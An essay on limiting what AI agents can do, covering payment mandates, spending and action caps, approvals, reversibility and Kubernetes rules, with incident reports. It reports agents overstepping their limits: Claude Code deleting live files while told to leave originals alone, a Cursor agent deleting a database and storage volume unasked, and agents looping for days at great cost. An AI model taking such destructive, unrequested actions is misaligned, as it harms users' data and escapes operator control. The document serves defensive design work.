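AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines three kinds of condition on an agent's payments. An *amount range* limits each payment, a *budget* limits the total of repeated payments, and a *recurrence* condition sets how often the agent may pay. The user needs all three. A mandate for weekly payments of up to $200, with no budget, maximum number of payments or expiry date, would allow $10,400 a year.

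A budget works only if someone keeps a record of earlier payments. Each merchant sees only its own sales, so the card provider is best placed to keep that record. AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected, which is meant to prevent several purchases on a single permission. This rule applies to the agent, which is untrusted under the protocol, so the card provider should enforce it too. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so the problem of sub-agents remains unsolved.

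OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* uses a simpler design that avoids the running count. It gives the merchant a payment token that works once, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. This caps the amount of one purchase, but something else has to limit how many tokens an agent can obtain.

### Three incidents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. The details of individual incidents are more useful than the total because they show which limits would have helped.

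In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair some software by working on copies and leaving the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. One of the copies contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that lead to another location, and these led to the live files. The agent wrote a script to clear the old copy. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* explains that the script protected the junctions but not the folders beneath them. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 live ones. It also destroyed the stored version history, and the developer had no remote backup. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

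A spending cap wouldn't have helped, because deletion is free. A cap on tool calls wouldn't have helped either, because one script did all the damage and counts as one call. A cap of 8,000 deletions, slightly more than the 7,332 files in the old copy, would have halted the script after about 15 seconds. The developer might still have lost up to 8,000 live files, depending on the order of deletion. Giving the agent read-only access to the live folder would have been the surest protection. The computer's file system would have to enforce both the deletion cap and the read-only access, since the script ran without further input from the model.

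In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). The agent ran on Claude. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent had run into an obstacle in its task and deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway without being asked.

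Even a cap of one deletion an hour would not have prevented the harm here, because the first deletion caused it. The agent needed to be blocked from deleting live storage unless a person approved it. The hosting company could also have kept the volume for a few days before erasing it.

Ye and Tan describe a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for 11 days, at a cost of $47,000. Ye and Tan take the story from another source and give few details, so it is weaker evidence than the figures from their own experiments.

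If the cost was steady, it came to about $178 an hour. A limit on the price of a single call would probably not have stopped the agents, because the total came from endless repetition, and an hourly cap of $200 would not have stopped them either. A total budget of $500 for the job would have halted them after about three hours, and a maximum number of rounds could have done so sooner. Ye and Tan compared eight tools for building agents and found that all of them offer a maximum number of rounds and a time limit, so developers often only need to choose a number.

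### Harm that has no price

Spending caps would have prevented only one of those three incidents. Limits on the number of actions may prevent harms that spending caps miss, depending on how the harm arises.

Limiting the number of actions an agent can take is useful because much of the damage agents do comes from volume. The lost files numbered 48,218, and hundreds of emails were deleted or archived. Such a limit can be set without putting a price on anything, and it works even if nobody foresaw the cause. It also slows the agent down, which gives people time to notice. RATION's results support these limits, which stopped attacks that involved no money. The idea goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. According to Du and colleagues, the report proposed building an acceptable level of risk into decisions about access to information.

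An agent can still do harm under a cap on the number of actions, because it needs only one email to send the customer list to a stranger. Such a cap also counts every action equally, so correcting a customer's postcode uses as much of the allowance as changing the bank account that receives their refund. The retailer could give riskier actions more points and cap the total, but the harm often depends on the content, and an email with the wrong attachment looks much like one with the right attachment. For the worst actions, the only cap low enough is zero, so someone has to approve each one, and people who approve too many requests stop reading them.

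The number of approvals is manageable if few actions are irreversible, and the organisation can often make more actions reversible. It can move deleted files to a recycle bin for 30 days, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and keep the old version of every edited record. Tom's Hardware reported that when William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some lecture notes, it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them from Dropbox, an online storage service. Once mistakes are reversible, a limit on the number of actions becomes useful again, because it reduces how many mistakes someone might have to undo.

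*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this approach to Kubernetes, which runs a company's programs across many machines. The rules let an agent make changes but not delete a running service or reduce its number of copies to zero. To delete something, the agent has to submit a proposal for review. Kubernetes itself enforces the rules, so they hold even if the agent steals a password and bypasses the other controls on it. The rules still let an agent cut a service from 50 copies to one, which could be nearly as bad as cutting it to zero. A relative limit, such as a reduction of at most 20% an hour, would prevent such a sudden drop.

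Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well these rules work, which is typical of the field. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes. It recommends tying an agent's authority to its safeguards, so that an agent with more freedom to act needs stricter budgets and a tested way to reverse its changes.

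The disagreement is ultimately about whether an organisation can list the irreversible actions in advance. The retailer can do this for its complaint agent because the agent has a fixed set of tools, and only a few, such as bank transfers and emails, have effects that can't be undone. The retailer could let the agent send up to 50 emails a day without approval, each with no attachments and only to the address on the customer's order. A faulty agent might then send 50 customers the wrong answer, but it couldn't send the customer list to a stranger.

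A coding agent is different because it can write and run any program, so nobody can list everything it might do. The number of commands it runs is a poor measure of the harm they could cause. The limit has to apply to what those programs can reach, so the agent should have a separate copy of the files, no password to the live database and no way to delete the backups.
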